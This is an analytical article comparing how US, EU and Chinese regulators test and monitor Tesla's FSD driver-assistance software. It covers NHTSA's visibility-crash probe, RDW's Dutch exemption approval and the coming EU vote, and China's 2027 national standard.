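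A driver who can see well in low sun may not know how badly it affects the cameras, so the driver depends on the system's alert. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes with missing or late alerts, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

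The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla filed its report on June 27, 2024, and started developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period. If the same limitations affected Tesla's published crash rates, those rates would be too low.

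NHTSA asked Tesla further questions in July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and in August it extended the deadline for some answers. Neither FSD investigation appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026. The visibility investigation shows the main weakness of checking software after its release. Three years after the fatal crash, NHTSA has not decided whether there is a defect, while Tesla has replaced the software several times.

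If NHTSA finds a defect, Tesla could probably fix it with a software update, as it did in the 2023 Autopilot recall. The agency would then have the same difficulty establishing whether the update had worked.

### How Tesla got approval in the Netherlands

A carmaker in the EU needs type approval, in which a national authority confirms that a design meets the rules before customers can use it. The main rules for driver assistance are in UN Regulation 171, which requires escalating warnings for inattentive drivers. Parts of FSD Supervised did not fit these rules.

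Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes the main differences between Tesla's FSD and the existing rules. The rules allowed hands-free driving only on motorways, but Tesla wanted it on other roads too. FSD can adjust its speed to surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. It also works as a single system, whereas the rules were written for separate functions such as lane keeping and speed control.

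Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. RDW granted a provisional approval on April 10, 2026, valid only in the Netherlands. Other member states can recognise that approval or wait for a vote on authorising the system throughout the EU.

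RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it did over 1,000 of its own test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD, and compared test cars with recent Teslas without the software. Electrek (2026) reports that the programme also included more than 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios.

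This is far more than NHTSA requires before an update, but 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to show whether the cars were safer by counting crashes. In the European figures that EVwire reported, Teslas driven by hand had one collision about every 2.1 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 42% chance of covering 1.8 million kilometres without a collision, so a collision-free record in the test cars would have been weak evidence that they were safer. RDW's staged tests were probably more informative, because the testers could create dangerous situations on purpose.

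Traficom says that Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland. If Tesla's drivers also did most of the European test driving, the data show how safe the software is when supervised by a trained employee, rather than by an owner who gets a tutorial and a quiz.

RDW has become more cautious in describing the result. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" and credited the strict monitoring of the driver. After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test.

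RDW also warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, because the software and its functions differ. That makes it harder to apply Tesla's North American crash rates to Europe, or to assume that the faults NHTSA is investigating exist in European cars.

### Objections and a confidential file

The campaign group ETSC sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. In ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), Mütze asked for evidence that the system prevents crashes that mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking do not. He asked how the car knows that a driver's hands are free to take the wheel, whether it notices a phone in the hand, and how hands-free driving affects reaction times. He also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use.

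Outsiders cannot check the answers. Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request, and RDW says it must protect commercially sensitive information. A carmaker has good reason to keep its software designs from competitors, but it is much harder to see why driver-monitoring test results should be secret, especially as Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management".

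Traficom, which was still assessing the system in June, raised concerns about drivers taking over from it. A hands-free driver has to reach for a wheel that may be turning while watching the road. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. The agency was particularly concerned about sudden errors on slippery roads and about overtaking on winding two-way roads, although its overall view of the system was positive.

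Another dispute was over the approved version's speed setting, which let drivers choose a maximum speed up to 50% above the limit the car had detected. On an 80 km/h road, that allows 120 km/h, which makes the braking distance 2.25 times as long. Tesla argued that a car needs some flexibility when it misreads a sign or other traffic is faster. Those situations justify some margin, but a 50% margin also makes deliberate speeding easy.

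After pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla cut the maximum to 10%, which would allow 88 km/h on the same road. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, attention warnings come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. National authorities obtained changes that the original approval had not required, which is an argument for having more than one authority examine a system.

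### The vote on December 15

By mid-September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had recognised the Dutch approval without doing their own testing, Popa reports. These five countries and the Netherlands have about 42 million people, less than a tenth of the EU's population. By early December, twelve states had recognised the approval, most recently Italy.

At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must support EU-wide approval, so the large countries matter most. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France had been one of the strongest critics, but its transport minister announced on December 4 that the country would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU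 Level*). The committee may vote on December 15, although Jakobi writes that the European Commission and the other parties still wanted technical changes first.

If the committee rejects the application, the existing national approvals will expire after six months. If it approves the application, Tesla can offer the system across the EU, and the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects the rule change to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same provisions.

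### Reporting after approval

After approval, Tesla must keep reporting on the system's operation and safety. RDW has temporarily raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly, and can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. RDW therefore gets regular information about the whole fleet, whereas NHTSA's order produces reports on individual crashes.

The public sees much less. RDW's explanation gives one summary figure: nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available "without any relevant incidents". At the collision rate for manual driving in EVwire's figures, the cars would have had about 11 collisions over that distance. The record is impressive if "relevant incidents" includes ordinary collisions, but RDW does not define the term.

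The distance also averages only about 600 kilometres per car. In the American studies of new users, attention kept declining over the first month, so many of these drivers may not yet have settled into their habits. Monthly reports could show whether the incident rate rises as owners get used to the software, and RDW could publish that trend without revealing anything about Tesla's designs.

### China's standard for 2027

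Driver assistance is far more common in China. About 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have systems that combine steering and speed control, and over 30% can follow a navigation route, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The government has responded with a mandatory national standard, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

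China's standard covers basic systems that stay in a single lane, basic systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on how the systems perform, what data they record, how they communicate with the driver and how carmakers train users. Carmakers must also provide safety guarantees.

Driver monitoring is central to the final draft. Once the software is on, the car must continuously detect whether the driver's hands are off the wheel and whether their eyes are off the road, Gasgoo reported. The draft set time limits for a series of escalating warnings and included rules for reducing the risk when a driver does not respond, such as how the car chooses a place to stop.

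The Chinese government also wants to change how carmakers describe these systems. The 2025 draft stated that Level 2 systems are not autonomous and that drivers must stay engaged. Li (2025) writes in *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* that this was partly meant to curb advertising terms such as "zero takeover".

Under a common standard, every company has to meet the same requirements from the start, which is an advantage over Europe's exemption for a single carmaker. But fixed rules can fall behind the software. Tesla began sending its system to some cars in China on December 4, less than a month before the standard takes effect.

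### The three approaches compared

| | Test before sale | Driver monitoring | Data made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No government test; carmakers certify their own cars | No specific federal requirement, but NHTSA can seek a recall if safeguards are inadequate | Individual serious crashes, with some details redacted and no mileage |
| European Union | Approval by a national authority, with an exemption process for new technology | Eye tracking, escalating warnings and a lockout | Summary statements from RDW; Tesla's assessment is confidential |
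| China, from January 2027 | Systems must meet the mandatory national standard | Continuous detection of hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, with escalating warnings | Cars must record data, but there is no known duty to publish it |
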